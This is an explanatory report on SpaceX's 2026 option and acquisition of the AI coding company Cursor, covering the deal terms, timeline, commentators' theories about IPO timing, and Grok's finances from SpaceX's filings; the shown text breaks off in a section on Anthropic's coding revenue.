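# Enterprise coding revenue and the pre-IPO logic of SpaceX's Cursor deal

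## The deal and the companies involved

Cursor is a program for writing software, with AI models that can write much of the code. On 21 April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, announced that it had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which gave it the right but not the obligation to do so. SpaceX had recently absorbed xAI, the Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, and was weeks away from first selling its shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Was the Cursor deal a move from consumer chat into business coding, where the AI company Anthropic was earning well, and did SpaceX time it for the IPO?

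SpaceX's filings and later releases give good support to the claim that it moved into business coding. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it pitched Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained with Cursor, more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot. The claim that SpaceX moved away from consumer chat goes too far, because it kept its consumer products and told investors it meant to earn more from them. It is plausible but unproven that the IPO determined the deal's April timing. Cursor was about to close a large funding round in the same weeks, which would explain the date about as well.

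### The companies

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. It launches rockets for governments and companies and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Those figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June version of its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. In 2025 the Starlink division made an operating profit, while the rocket and AI divisions lost money.

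xAI dates from 2023 and released its first Grok model that November. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network that used to be Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Because Musk controlled all of these companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts as though they had been together before the mergers. This is easy to trip over when reading the numbers: SpaceX's results for 2025 include a full year of Grok and X, neither of which it owned at the time. The AI business has also changed its name twice. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, dates the change from xAI to SpaceXAI to July 2026, and by the end of November SpaceX was calling it SpaceXSI.

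Grok is a family of language models that consumers mostly use as a chatbot, on X or in Grok's own app. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, by SpaceX's estimate, and about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. By April, xAI was already selling companies subscriptions called Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, but The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026) describes business adoption before the purchase as limited. Code was a particular weakness. Until 14 May, about three weeks after the option, xAI had no coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) calls that agent xAI's initial push into professional coding.

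Four founders from MIT set up Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, in 2022. Nearly everyone calls the company Cursor too. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, was 25 when SpaceX signed the purchase. *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), by the financial data firm PitchBook, put Cursor at more than 1 million daily users in April.

SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Anthropic is also a supplier to Cursor, because Claude is one of the models Cursor's users can choose. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented computing capacity from SpaceX, which made it one of SpaceX's biggest customers shortly before the purchase. The full fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, although either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. At $15 billion a year, the rent equals about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

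### How Cursor works

AI help for programmers began as autocomplete, in which the software guesses the next few lines as the programmer types. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) credits GitHub Copilot with pioneering it in 2021. Cursor's assistant followed in 2023. In its post on the completed sale, Cursor said it had gone from completing lines of code to "building AI teammates that you can give real work to".

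Giving an agent a piece of work goes roughly like this:

1. The user describes a task in ordinary language, for instance fixing a bug or adding a login page, and picks a model from a menu.
2. Cursor sends the model the request, together with the parts of the existing code that seem relevant.
3. The model replies with edits to make or commands to run, such as the project's tests.
4. Cursor carries these out and sends the results back, and the model decides what to do next. This can go on for many rounds.
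5. The user looks over the changes and keeps or rejects them.

Programmers call the software that runs this loop a harness. The model makes the decisions, but Cursor owns the harness, and a user can switch to another company's model without leaving the editor. Teams also use Cursor to review each other's code and merge it into the shared version. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* argues that Cursor was becoming the place where people and agents do that work together.

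Cursor offers its own coding model, Composer, alongside models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, Ehsan (2026) writes that developers picked Cursor partly because it felt neutral about which model powered it. But Tunguz (2026), an investor, pointed out in April that Cursor relied on model suppliers with competing products, and that this squeezed its margins. A strong model of its own would have helped, but training one takes a great many specialised chips. VKTR reported that Cursor admitted lacking them in a blog post on the day of the announcement. SpaceX had those chips, which gave Cursor a reason to want the deal that was unrelated to any IPO.

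The sale did not solve the supplier problem. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, saying it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. The models were still available in early December, with no new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

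### The dates

- 2 February 2026: SpaceX takes over xAI, creating a company then valued at $1.25 trillion, according to Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Files Confidential IPO* (2026).
- 30 March: SpaceX confidentially files a draft prospectus for its IPO.
- 21 April: SpaceX announces its option on Cursor.
- 12 June: SpaceX lists its shares at $135 each, according to MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026).
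- 16 June: SpaceX discloses a binding merger agreement with Cursor, which the Associated Press (2026) reported the same day.
- 14 August: the purchase takes effect, as Verdict (2026) reported from a regulatory filing.
- 30 November: SpaceX renames Cursor "Grok Build", as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that day.

SpaceX submitted its draft confidentially on 30 March, the date on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Many accounts give the date as 1 April, which is when Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) broke the news, citing unnamed sources.

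Anysphere granted SpaceX the option on Cursor on 19 April, two days before the public heard of it, according to the merger agreement as quoted in Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* (2026). That was 20 days after SpaceX filed its draft prospectus and 54 days before it listed. The first draft was filed too early to describe a signed Cursor agreement, which the June version covers in its opening summary.

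The name "Grok Build" predates Cursor's renaming. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* presented the May 2026 coding agent, which runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Since 30 November, the name has covered both that tool and the editor formerly called Cursor. According to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026), the terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness, and the editor still supports other companies' models.

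### Three financial terms

Young AI companies grow so fast that last year's revenue is of little use to an investor, and people who write about these companies use a few shortcuts.

- **Run-rate revenue** is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company whose monthly revenue climbs evenly from $50 million in January to $200 million in December ends the year with a run-rate of $2.4 billion, though it earned only $1.5 billion.
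- **Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI products is mostly computing and model fees. If a customer pays $20 a month and serving that customer costs $15, the gross margin is 25%.
- **Revenue multiple** is a company's value divided by its yearly or run-rate revenue. PitchBook set the $60 billion price against a run-rate of $2 billion for Cursor, which gives a multiple of 30.

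By June Cursor was reporting about $2.6 billion in annualised business revenue, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026). At that level, the $60 billion price is about 23 times revenue, though this revenue figure may not count exactly the same customers as the earlier one. The multiple also leaves out costs, which were the main doubt about Cursor. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, quotes a *Fortune* colleague's view that Cursor would have to fix its unit economics (what it makes or loses on each customer) before any IPO of its own.

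### Revenue and motive

The evidence on the deal varies greatly in quality. Commentators in April had little to work with because SpaceX's announcement was only 72 words long, by PitchBook's count. Company accounts and investor documents give much firmer evidence of what Grok, Cursor and Anthropic were earning. Surveys of developers and counts of model usage help to show whether Grok was behind in coding. SpaceX's filings give its official reasons for the deal and the exact terms and dates, and anyone can use the terms to calculate what paying in shares cost the existing owners. Results since the listing, which nobody had in April, are now available too.

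Revenue is easier to establish because it leaves invoices and bank records, auditors check the yearly figures, and a company that misstates them in a prospectus can expect lawsuits. Run-rates are less reliable because companies choose which month to annualize and often give reporters the figure without supporting accounts, though later results usually expose an inaccurate one.

SpaceX's motive for the deal is hard to verify. The company wrote in its prospectus that it considers software development a strategically important use of AI. Its managers may well have believed this, but they would have written the same thing if they had mainly wanted a better story for investors, and no auditor can check which is true.

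The timing of the deal doesn't show whether the IPO motivated it. In late March, SpaceX was telling prospective investors to expect executive briefings in April, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Plans April Investor Briefings as IPO Questions Swirl* (2026), so the Cursor announcement came at a convenient time for anyone selling shares. But The Next Web reported in June that, before SpaceX stepped in, Cursor was on track to raise $2 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive and Nvidia at a $50 billion valuation. Even a buyer with no IPO planned would have had good reason to act before that round closed and the price rose. OpenAI had also reportedly looked into buying Cursor the year before, so waiting carried some risk of losing the company to another buyer.

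SpaceX went ahead with the purchase four days after listing, but this is weak evidence about its motives in April. If it had wanted Cursor mainly as something to show IPO investors, it had less need of the company once it had sold the shares. However, walking away would have cost it $10 billion, which gave it a strong reason to complete the purchase whatever its motives had been.

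## What commentators said in April 2026

The only reason SpaceX gave for the deal in its announcement was that it wanted to build an excellent coding AI with Cursor, so commentators suggested others. Most thought SpaceX was trying to catch up in coding, but they disagreed about what it would get from Cursor and whether the deal would make SpaceX's shares easier or harder to sell.

### What the writers had to go on

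Reporters could establish the price, the $10 billion alternative and a few phrases from SpaceX's post on X. PitchBook noted that the post left open whether the agreement was binding and whether other companies could still bid. Much of the other information came from a handful of newsrooms, so several articles that give the same number may all rest on one report. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* relied on The Information, a technology news site, in describing the $10 billion as a breakup fee. eWeek's *SpaceX Strikes Potential $60B Deal to Acquire AI Startup Cursor* took its figure for xAI's losses from the Financial Times. PitchBook used The Information for xAI's spending and TechCrunch for Cursor's funding talks.

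Commentators' explanations of the deal were mostly inference. AP (2026) wrote that Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers" was likely part of the attraction for SpaceX. The word "likely" shows that AP was guessing, but its guess relied on SpaceX's own pitch, which is the source of the quoted phrase.

Some of the writers also had interests in the matter. Tomasz Tunguz is a venture investor, and venture investors gain when large companies pay high prices for startups. Malik (2026), a writer who also invests, questioned "the meaning of money itself" in response to the price. Everest Group, the consultancy that published *SpaceX-Cursor deal amid the vertical integration wars*, sells advice on technology strategy and told readers in its headline to "go full-stack or fall behind". PitchBook's customers are investors, who would lose money if they acted on a flattering account. These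 interests don't make the writers wrong, but they are a reason to consider each argument separately.

### Consumer chat, coding and Grok

The case for reading the deal as a well-timed move into business coding has five premises:

1. Grok's consumer chat cost more than it earned.
2. Business coding paid.
3. Grok could not win that market alone.
4. Cursor offered a way in.
5. The coming IPO made it worth acting at once.

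Commentators argued for different parts of this case, and Olson (2026) came closest on consumer chat in *Musk Chases the Smart AI Money in $60 Billion Deal*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of 24 April. Olson wrote that "blitzscaling", the practice of growing very fast to dominate a market, had made fortunes in social media, ride-hailing and streaming but had done much less for AI companies, and that Musk's expensive partnership with Cursor showed how futile it could be. A plausible economic reason for the difference is that another user adds little to the costs of an established social network, while a chatbot needs fresh computing for every answer and users on the free plan pay nothing towards it.

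Other writers had only a loss figure for the whole of xAI, which eWeek cited as $6.4 billion for 2025. That figure includes the cost of training new models, so it doesn't show that the chatbot lost money on its own.

The claim that business coding made money had more support. Reuters' *SpaceX Holds Option to Buy AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described coding as a business where AI companies had found "early commercial traction". Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026) counted it among the most lucrative uses of AI, and Tunguz ranked it above chatbots, search and image generation as AI's most important market. Malik looked at SpaceX's competitors, noting that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of semi-retirement to drive a team trying to catch Anthropic in coding, and that OpenAI had just revamped Codex, its coding agent. This is good evidence that large companies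 expected coding to bring in a lot of revenue. It is weaker evidence of profit, because coding tools can sell well and still be expensive to provide, and Cursor's thin margins were already a known worry.

Commentators hardly disputed that Grok was weak in coding, because Musk had more or less conceded it. The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* (2026) quoted an admission that Grok "is currently behind in coding". Musk had also said in March that xAI was not built right the first time and needed rebuilding from the ground up. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as part of an effort to catch up, and The Decoder wrote that it would fill a gap xAI had struggled to fill by itself. xAI had tried a cheaper remedy first. According to The AI Corner, it hired two senior product engineers from Cursor in March, both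 of whom reported directly to Musk.

The evidence from April shows that Grok was weak and that SpaceX wanted help quickly, but it doesn't show that xAI would have failed without Cursor. A company can be behind and still be able to catch up. Google, Malik's example, was also chasing Anthropic, despite having its own chips, strong models and an enormous number of users. xAI kept building its own coding agent and released it in May, while the option on Cursor was still open.

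### What SpaceX would get from Cursor

Tunguz gave the clearest account of how Cursor offered a way into the coding market. Tunguz argued that a company needs computing power, good models and distribution (a product that already reaches customers) to succeed with coding agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three. xAI had computing power and models but had lost most of its developers. Its traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had fallen about 90% from its peak. Cursor had millions of developers but depended on competitors for its models, so each company had what the other needed.

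Everest Group saw the deal as vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of making and selling a product. It thought SpaceX had been signalling the move for months.

Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, put more weight on the sales force. Ding wrote that xAI had no enterprise contracts and no real base of developers before the deal, and that Cursor would bring salespeople who knew how to sell to big companies and had dealt with Fortune 500 purchasing departments for years. This overstates the contrast a little, since xAI was already offering business subscriptions, though few companies had bought them. But the point about purchasing departments is a good one, because a large company can take months to approve a new software supplier, and a better model doesn't shorten that by much.

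Tunguz described the terms as a call option. Normally the holder of one pays a fee at the start and then pays the agreed price if it decides to go ahead. SpaceX's terms look different but come to much the same thing:

- If SpaceX walked away, it would owe Cursor $10 billion.
- If it bought Cursor, it would pay $60 billion.
- It would therefore spend the first $10 billion either way, and the decision to buy would cost a further $50 billion.

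That $50 billion matches the valuation at which Cursor was raising money from other investors that month. Tech Brew pointed out that SpaceX could also keep any improvements to Grok from the partnership, even if it never bought the company. So the purchase made sense only if owning Cursor was worth $50 billion more to SpaceX than working with it.

PitchBook expected SpaceX to buy Cursor if the two companies trained a coding model that rivaled Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and otherwise to pay the $10 billion and leave. SpaceX signed in June, before Grok 4.5 came out in July. It may have seen early results that it liked, or it may have wanted Cursor regardless of how the model turned out.

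Another explanation was that SpaceX wanted Cursor's data. Tech Brew wrote that product feedback and "usage signals" from Cursor could sharpen Grok's coding, and PitchBook listed Cursor's proprietary coding data among the things SpaceX was paying for. Each session with a coding agent records a real problem, an attempted solution and whether the developer accepted it. Published code mostly lacks failed attempts, which help teach a model what to avoid. Cursor had already trained Composer on data from its users. The value of the data also helps explain why SpaceX might agree to pay $10 billion for a partnership alone, because better training data would improve Grok even if SpaceX never bought Cursor.

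The customers and the data would both be worth much less if developers left. PitchBook considered Cursor's openness to every company's models its strongest protection against competitors, and it expected SpaceX to push users towards its own model, Grok. That could drive developers away. But if SpaceX kept Cursor open to other models, developers who preferred Claude to Grok on 20 April would have no reason to change their minds on the 22nd. Cursor could certainly bring SpaceX revenue, but it could bring Grok users only if Grok got better, and distribution alone would not improve the model.

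### What Cursor would get

A month before the deal, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Cursor's crossroads* that Cursor had grown faster than almost any other startup, but that competition from Anthropic and OpenAI could bring it to "a crashing halt". Sacra later wrote that the shift towards agents working in the terminal had forced Cursor to declare a state of emergency and prioritise training its own model. The deal therefore looks like a rescue for Cursor, or at least well-paid protection against these threats.

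According to The AI Corner, Cursor would gain at least $10 billion even if the purchase fell through, enough computing power to train Composer, and some leverage against suppliers who might cut off its access to their models. The last point was based on what happened to Windsurf, another coding tool. When OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, Anthropic immediately stopped supplying it with Claude.

The Windsurf case seems to suggest the opposite, however. Anthropic cut Windsurf off because a competitor was about to own it, and selling to SpaceX would put Cursor in the same position. OpenAI's August announcement that it would withdraw its models from Cursor fits this better than the idea of leverage. SpaceX could give Cursor a replacement for its suppliers, if the replacement was good enough, but the sale also gave those suppliers a reason to leave.

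Commentators also disagreed about the money. PitchBook thought Cursor was the clear winner and described the $10 billion as "free funding". Auld, in *xAI Cursor*, doubted that it was free. Auld's gut feeling was that most of it would go straight back to xAI as payment for computing, much as in OpenAI's deals the year before. If so, the exit fee would cost SpaceX much less than $10 billion, and Cursor would have less to spend on anything else. Auld also thought SpaceX deciding not to buy Cursor would be a bad sign for the company, because it would suggest that Cursor had spent months on training and failed to make a competitive model.

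### Renting out the chips instead

By May some commentators had concluded that SpaceX's future in AI lay in its data centres. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), written after Anthropic had agreed to rent computing from SpaceX, described more than a million specialised chips at two sites that now looked "too good to waste on Grok". It quoted a source named Dessai, who thought the race to develop models might already be over and that infrastructure was the business with room left to grow. On 12 May Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on technology strategy, similarly advised Musk to "double down on serving other companies".

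This reading fits the Anthropic lease very well but the Cursor deal rather badly. A company that is giving up on models has little reason to pay up to $60 billion for a partner in training one. Cursor could still make sense as a customer that would keep the chips in use, which is roughly what Auld suspected, but that is a lot to pay for a customer. The release of Grok 4.5 in July is also evidence against the idea that SpaceX was giving up on models.

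In *AI in the Sky*, Siegler treated Musk's companies as parts of one enormous bet on AI, with Cursor and perhaps the French AI company Mistral as additions. On this view, SpaceX didn't have to choose between renting out chips and selling software. But the same view would fit nearly any purchase Musk made, so it can't explain why he wanted Cursor in April.

### Whether the deal helped the IPO

Several writers connected the deal to SpaceX's planned IPO. AP described SpaceX as looking for ways to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI "ahead of a planned Wall Street debut", but did not say the listing was the motive. Powered by AI's *SpaceX is working with Cursor* (2026) went further, writing that the deal "can only be seen in the context" of the offering, since investors might see the work with Cursor as another source of value. eWeek thought SpaceX was strengthening its identity as an AI company.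 Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Eyes $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* made the strongest claim, that the timing "isn't accidental" and that a fast-growing software business would bolster the IPO story.

Knowledge Hub Media based its argument on timing, but timing can be coincidental. Tech Brew noted that the announcement also came less than a week before the trial between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that OpenAI had been an early investor in Cursor. The same reasoning would make the deal a move in the lawsuit.

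PitchBook's figures offer better support for the IPO reading, although PitchBook drew a different conclusion. It valued SpaceX's rockets and satellites at around $1.5 trillion, against a rumoured IPO valuation of $2 trillion. It called the remaining $500 billion "narrative premium", and that narrative rested mainly on xAI. If the announcement raised this premium by 2%, the gain on paper would equal the $10 billion exit fee. At the $1.75 trillion valuation that eWeek reported, the premium falls to $250 billion and the required gain rises to 4%, which is still small. These calculations rest on an analyst's estimate and on rumours, and they show only that SpaceX had an incentive, not that anyone there acted on it.

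PitchBook thought the deal weakened SpaceX's case to investors, calling it "significant noise" around an otherwise exciting company. In its view, xAI was absorbing huge amounts of capital with "no clear path to competitive parity" with the leading AI companies. xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in the year before the deal and paid down about $17.5 billion of debt in March 2026. Now SpaceX was committing at least another $10 billion. PitchBook wanted investors to ask how much more money xAI would need to compete, and whether that money would do more good in Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, or in Starlink.

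Martin Peers of The Information reached a similar view in a column titled *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*. Peers wrote that Musk would consider buying Cursor mainly because xAI "can't catch up to industry leaders in coding". SpaceX had paid $250 billion in stock for xAI in early February, and Peers asked what SpaceX's shareholders had got for that. He wrote that the marketing pitch for the IPO had become "a bit more complicated". PitchBook called the deal "a clear admission" that xAI was far behind, and reasoned that a company with competitive models would not pay an outside team to train them on its own chips.

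That inference is a little too quick, because companies with good products do buy others for their customers or their data. But Peers and PitchBook raise a difficulty for the IPO reading. If the deal advertised xAI's weakness a few weeks before the share sale, it was an odd way to impress investors. The best answer is probably that Musk had already discussed the weakness publicly in March, so investors who followed the company learned mostly about the proposed solution from the deal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the weakness or the solution would matter more to buyers. Musk and his colleagues' motive depends on the effect they expected, and an outside analyst's disapproval is poor evidence of that.

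PitchBook also suggested that the Cursor deal's vague schedule would allow SpaceX to leave the details out of its prospectus. That would have strongly supported the IPO reading, since SpaceX would have had the publicity without the disclosure. However, the June version of the prospectus described the agreement, so this suggestion was wrong.

The view of the deal as an admission of weakness persisted after the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, an early donor to OpenAI, took the purchase as a sign that SpaceX lacked AI capability of its own. Hoffman compared the company to IAC, a holding company known for serial acquisitions. By then, Musk's 11 original co-founders at xAI had all left. Peers softened somewhat in July, after Grok 4.5 appeared, remarking with some surprise in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that SpaceX's AI unit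 was producing things "of value to businesses". That is far from catching up with Anthropic, but in April Peers had doubted that shareholders had got much at all for their $250 billion.

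## What Grok earned and cost before the deal

In April, nobody outside SpaceX could properly check whether Grok's consumer chat cost more than it earned. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, a month after announcing the Cursor option. The prospectus included audited 2025 accounts for the AI segment (Grok, X and the data centres behind them) and unaudited accounts for the first three months of 2026. The segment clearly spent far more than it took in, but it is much less clear that the chatbot caused the shortfall, because most of the money went on developing models and building data centres.

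### The AI segment beside Starlink

These figures, in billions of dollars, come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Starlink columns cover SpaceX's entire Connectivity division.

| | AI, 2025 | AI, Jan–Mar 2026 | Starlink, 2025 | Starlink, Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 11.39 | 3.26 |
| Direct costs of providing the service | 2.18 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 1.65 |
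| Research and development | 5.06 | 2.38 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Sales, administration and legal | 1.83 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Restructuring | 0.49 | −0.01 | none | none |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.36 | −2.47 | +4.42 | +1.19 |
| Capital spending | 12.73 | 7.72 | 4.18 | 1.33 |

In 2025 the AI segment spent almost three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Without that segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion instead of a loss of $2.6 billion. Before any capital spending, Starlink's profit covered about 70% of the AI loss in 2025 and less than half of it in early 2026. Much of the rest came from investors and lenders, so Tunguz (2026), writing the day after the prospectus came out, was only partly right that Starlink funds the enterprise.

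Adding the capital spending to the loss would count some of the money twice, because the loss already includes part of it as depreciation. SpaceX spreads the price of a server over the five or six years it expects to use the machine, so a $600 million batch with a six-year life adds $100 million of depreciation to each year's costs. Most of what SpaceX spent on AI data centres in 2025 and early 2026 will be recorded as an expense in later years, regardless of how many people use Grok by then.

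The segment's cash use is better measured by leaving out depreciation and counting capital spending in full. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the segment's 2025 free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at negative $14 billion. SpaceX's own numbers give about the same result, with $12.7 billion of capital spending and a $1.2 billion loss before depreciation, share-based pay and restructuring.

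Some of the operating loss had nothing to do with Grok. The $487 million restructuring charge was for settlements with former Twitter employees. SpaceX also wrote off $786 million in 2025 on acquired assets such as a brand, a user base and advertiser relationships, most of which presumably came with Twitter. Together these would make up about a fifth of the loss. But the operating loss excludes interest, and nearly all of SpaceX's $22 billion of debt at the end of 2025 belonged to X and xAI.

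### How little came from Grok

Advertising on X brought in $1.84 billion in 2025, or 58% of the AI segment's revenue. The other $1.36 billion came from X and Grok subscriptions, from companies that pay to use X's data, and from developers who pay to connect their own software to Grok. SpaceX doesn't give a separate figure for Grok, but the changes from year to year put a rough upper limit on it:

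1. In 2024, substantially all of the segment's revenue came from X, so Grok's own revenue was close to zero.
2. In 2025, revenue from everything except advertising grew by $465 million.
3. Data licensing made up $88 million of that growth, and the data comes from X.
4. This leaves $377 million, of which $365 million came from X and Grok subscriptions and about $12 million from everything else.

So unless X's subscription revenue fell, Grok earned at most about $380 million in 2025, or 12% of the segment's revenue. It probably earned less, since X's subscription revenue grew by $157 million in 2024 and may well have kept growing.

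Sacra estimates the split at about $1.8 billion from advertising, $900 million from X's other business and $500 million from Grok. Its figure for Grok is above the limit, perhaps because it counts part of what X's subscribers pay as Grok revenue. That would be fair, since those subscribers also get access to xAI's latest models. Even on Sacra's estimate, Grok brought in less than a sixth of the segment's revenue. Neither the limit nor Sacra's figure for Grok includes any advertising that Grok helped X sell.

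The $12 million in the last step matters most for the Cursor deal because it includes any growth in what developers paid for access to Grok. The same subtraction for the first quarter of 2026 leaves only about $2 million of growth over a year earlier. These remainders are rough, since a rise in one item can offset a fall in another, and companies that bought Grok Business would appear under subscriptions. Still, SpaceX seems to have been earning very little from developers shortly before it agreed to pay up to $60 billion for a company that sold to them.

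Subscription revenue from X and Grok was growing quickly, however, and in the first quarter it was $177 million higher than a year before. Advertising revenue fell by $100 million over the same period, which SpaceX blamed on an overhaul of its advertising system. As a result, advertising was no longer the larger part of the segment's revenue. After the deal, with compute leases and Cursor included, the segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

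### Users, subscribers and prices

Grok's AI features had 117 million users in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. SpaceX's measure is generous because it counts anyone with an account who used the features at least once in 30 days, which could include a person who asked Grok about a single post on X. The figures are management's estimates and are not part of the audited accounts.

Far fewer people paid. At the end of March, 1.9 million subscribed to Grok directly, through SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok or SuperGrok Heavy, and another 4.4 million paid for one of X's Premium plans. Direct subscribers had roughly doubled from 0.9 million in December, but the December count doesn't list Lite, the most basic plan, so some of the growth may have come from that plan.

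About 1.6% of Grok's monthly users subscribed to it directly. Even if every X subscriber also used Grok, only 5.4% of its monthly users would have paid for Grok or X.

The accounts also imply that the average subscriber to X or Grok paid less than $28 a month in the first quarter. The AI segment had $475 million in non-advertising revenue, or $158 million a month, and about 5.6 million paying subscribers on average. That comes to $28 a month each, but some of that revenue came from data licensing and developers.

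### Why consumer chat is expensive

Every answer from a chatbot requires more computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and chips must run a calculation through the model for each one. Many models also work through a problem before they answer, producing text that the user may never see. SpaceX notes that this can make the total processing "substantially higher" than the length of the answer suggests.

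Most people use Grok for free. X pays for its free users by showing them ads. But SpaceX describes its advertising business as the sale of ads on X, so a conversation in Grok's own app would bring in no advertising revenue directly.

Subscriptions do less to cover Grok's costs than one might expect, because subscribers pay a flat fee. Someone who uses Grok for hours a day pays the same as someone on the same plan who opens it twice a month, at least until the heavy user reaches the plan's limits. Subscriptions also tend to attract a product's heaviest users. Many developers who connect their software to Grok pay for what they use, so revenue from them rises with the cost of serving them.

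SpaceX's 2025 accounts give some support to the idea that chat was expensive to run. Infrastructure and cloud costs within the segment's direct costs rose by $412 million, which SpaceX attributed to increased subscriber revenue. Subscription revenue rose by $365 million, so each extra dollar from subscribers came with about $1.13 of extra computing costs, although some of that computing may have been for X.

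In the next quarter, by contrast, subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while the segment's direct costs rose by only $5 million. A fall in write-offs offset higher payments to X's creators and payment processors, so the cost of computing for customers seems to have barely changed. Grok may have become much cheaper to run, or SpaceX may have counted more of its computing as research, where depreciation on chips rose by $908 million. The published accounts don't show which.

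SpaceX, by contrast, has to pay for training before anyone can use a model, and the cost is the same however many people use it. The segment's $5.06 billion of research and development spending in 2025 comes to about $57 for each person using Grok that December, or about $5,600 for each direct subscriber.

SpaceX would need about 15 million subscribers paying $28 a month to cover that research spending, even if answering their questions cost nothing. In March it had 6.3 million, most of whom were paying for X. A chatbot with ten times as many subscribers could cover the same training bill at a tenth of the cost per subscriber, which gives the company with the most popular chatbot a large advantage.

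### How much of the loss was due to chat

Research and development was equal to 80% of the AI segment's operating loss in 2025. It had more than quadrupled in a year, from $1.18 billion, and that increase explains most of the growth in the loss. SpaceX attributed it to three things:

- depreciation on chips, up $1.67 billion
- infrastructure and cloud computing, up $1.44 billion
- staff and overheads, up $775 million

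SpaceX says this spending is mainly for training Grok and developing new AI products. But the same model can answer consumers' questions and write companies' software, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the spending to the chatbot. If SpaceX had closed the chatbot and kept trying to build a good coding model, it would still have needed the researchers and most of the chips.

The cost of the data centres is even harder to attribute to chat, because Anthropic was renting capacity in them by May. Spending on this scale was also normal for companies competing in AI. Tunguz compared SpaceX's $12.7 billion with about $80 billion each at Microsoft and Amazon.

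The segment's direct costs were $2.18 billion in 2025, equal to about a third of the operating loss. Running Grok must have cost a good deal less than that, because direct costs also include hosting X and paying its creators. The segment's revenue exceeded its direct costs, with a gross margin of 32% in 2025 and 44% in early 2026.

This estimate depends on where SpaceX records the cost of answering free users. Its descriptions of direct costs and research both include depreciation on data-centre equipment, with no explanation of how it divides the cost of a chip used for both. If SpaceX recorded much of the cost of free use under research, chat lost more than estimated.

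Chat also accounts for some of the sales, administration and legal costs. Since January 2026, for example, plaintiffs have sued over explicit images of real people that Grok allegedly generated without their consent, and a coding tool is unlikely to lead to such lawsuits.

Grok, whose main product was consumer chat, came nowhere near covering all of its costs, including training. Its revenue was at most a few hundred million dollars, while research cost billions. Moving into coding would not reduce research costs, and SpaceX warned investors that its computing agreement with Cursor might raise them. The financial case for the move therefore depends on whether business customers would pay enough for coding to cover the costs that chat had not.

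## What business coding earned for Anthropic and Cursor

By April 2026 businesses were paying a great deal for AI coding, but there was little evidence that Anthropic or Cursor made a profit from it. Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit came in the April to June quarter, so SpaceX didn't have that result when it agreed the option on Cursor. Anthropic sells its own models, while Cursor relied heavily on other companies' models, so some of what Cursor's customers paid went to Anthropic.

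### Anthropic and Claude Code

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Claude Code's revenue run-rate at $1 billion by November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total run-rate that February was $14 billion, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, so Claude Code accounted for about 18% of it.

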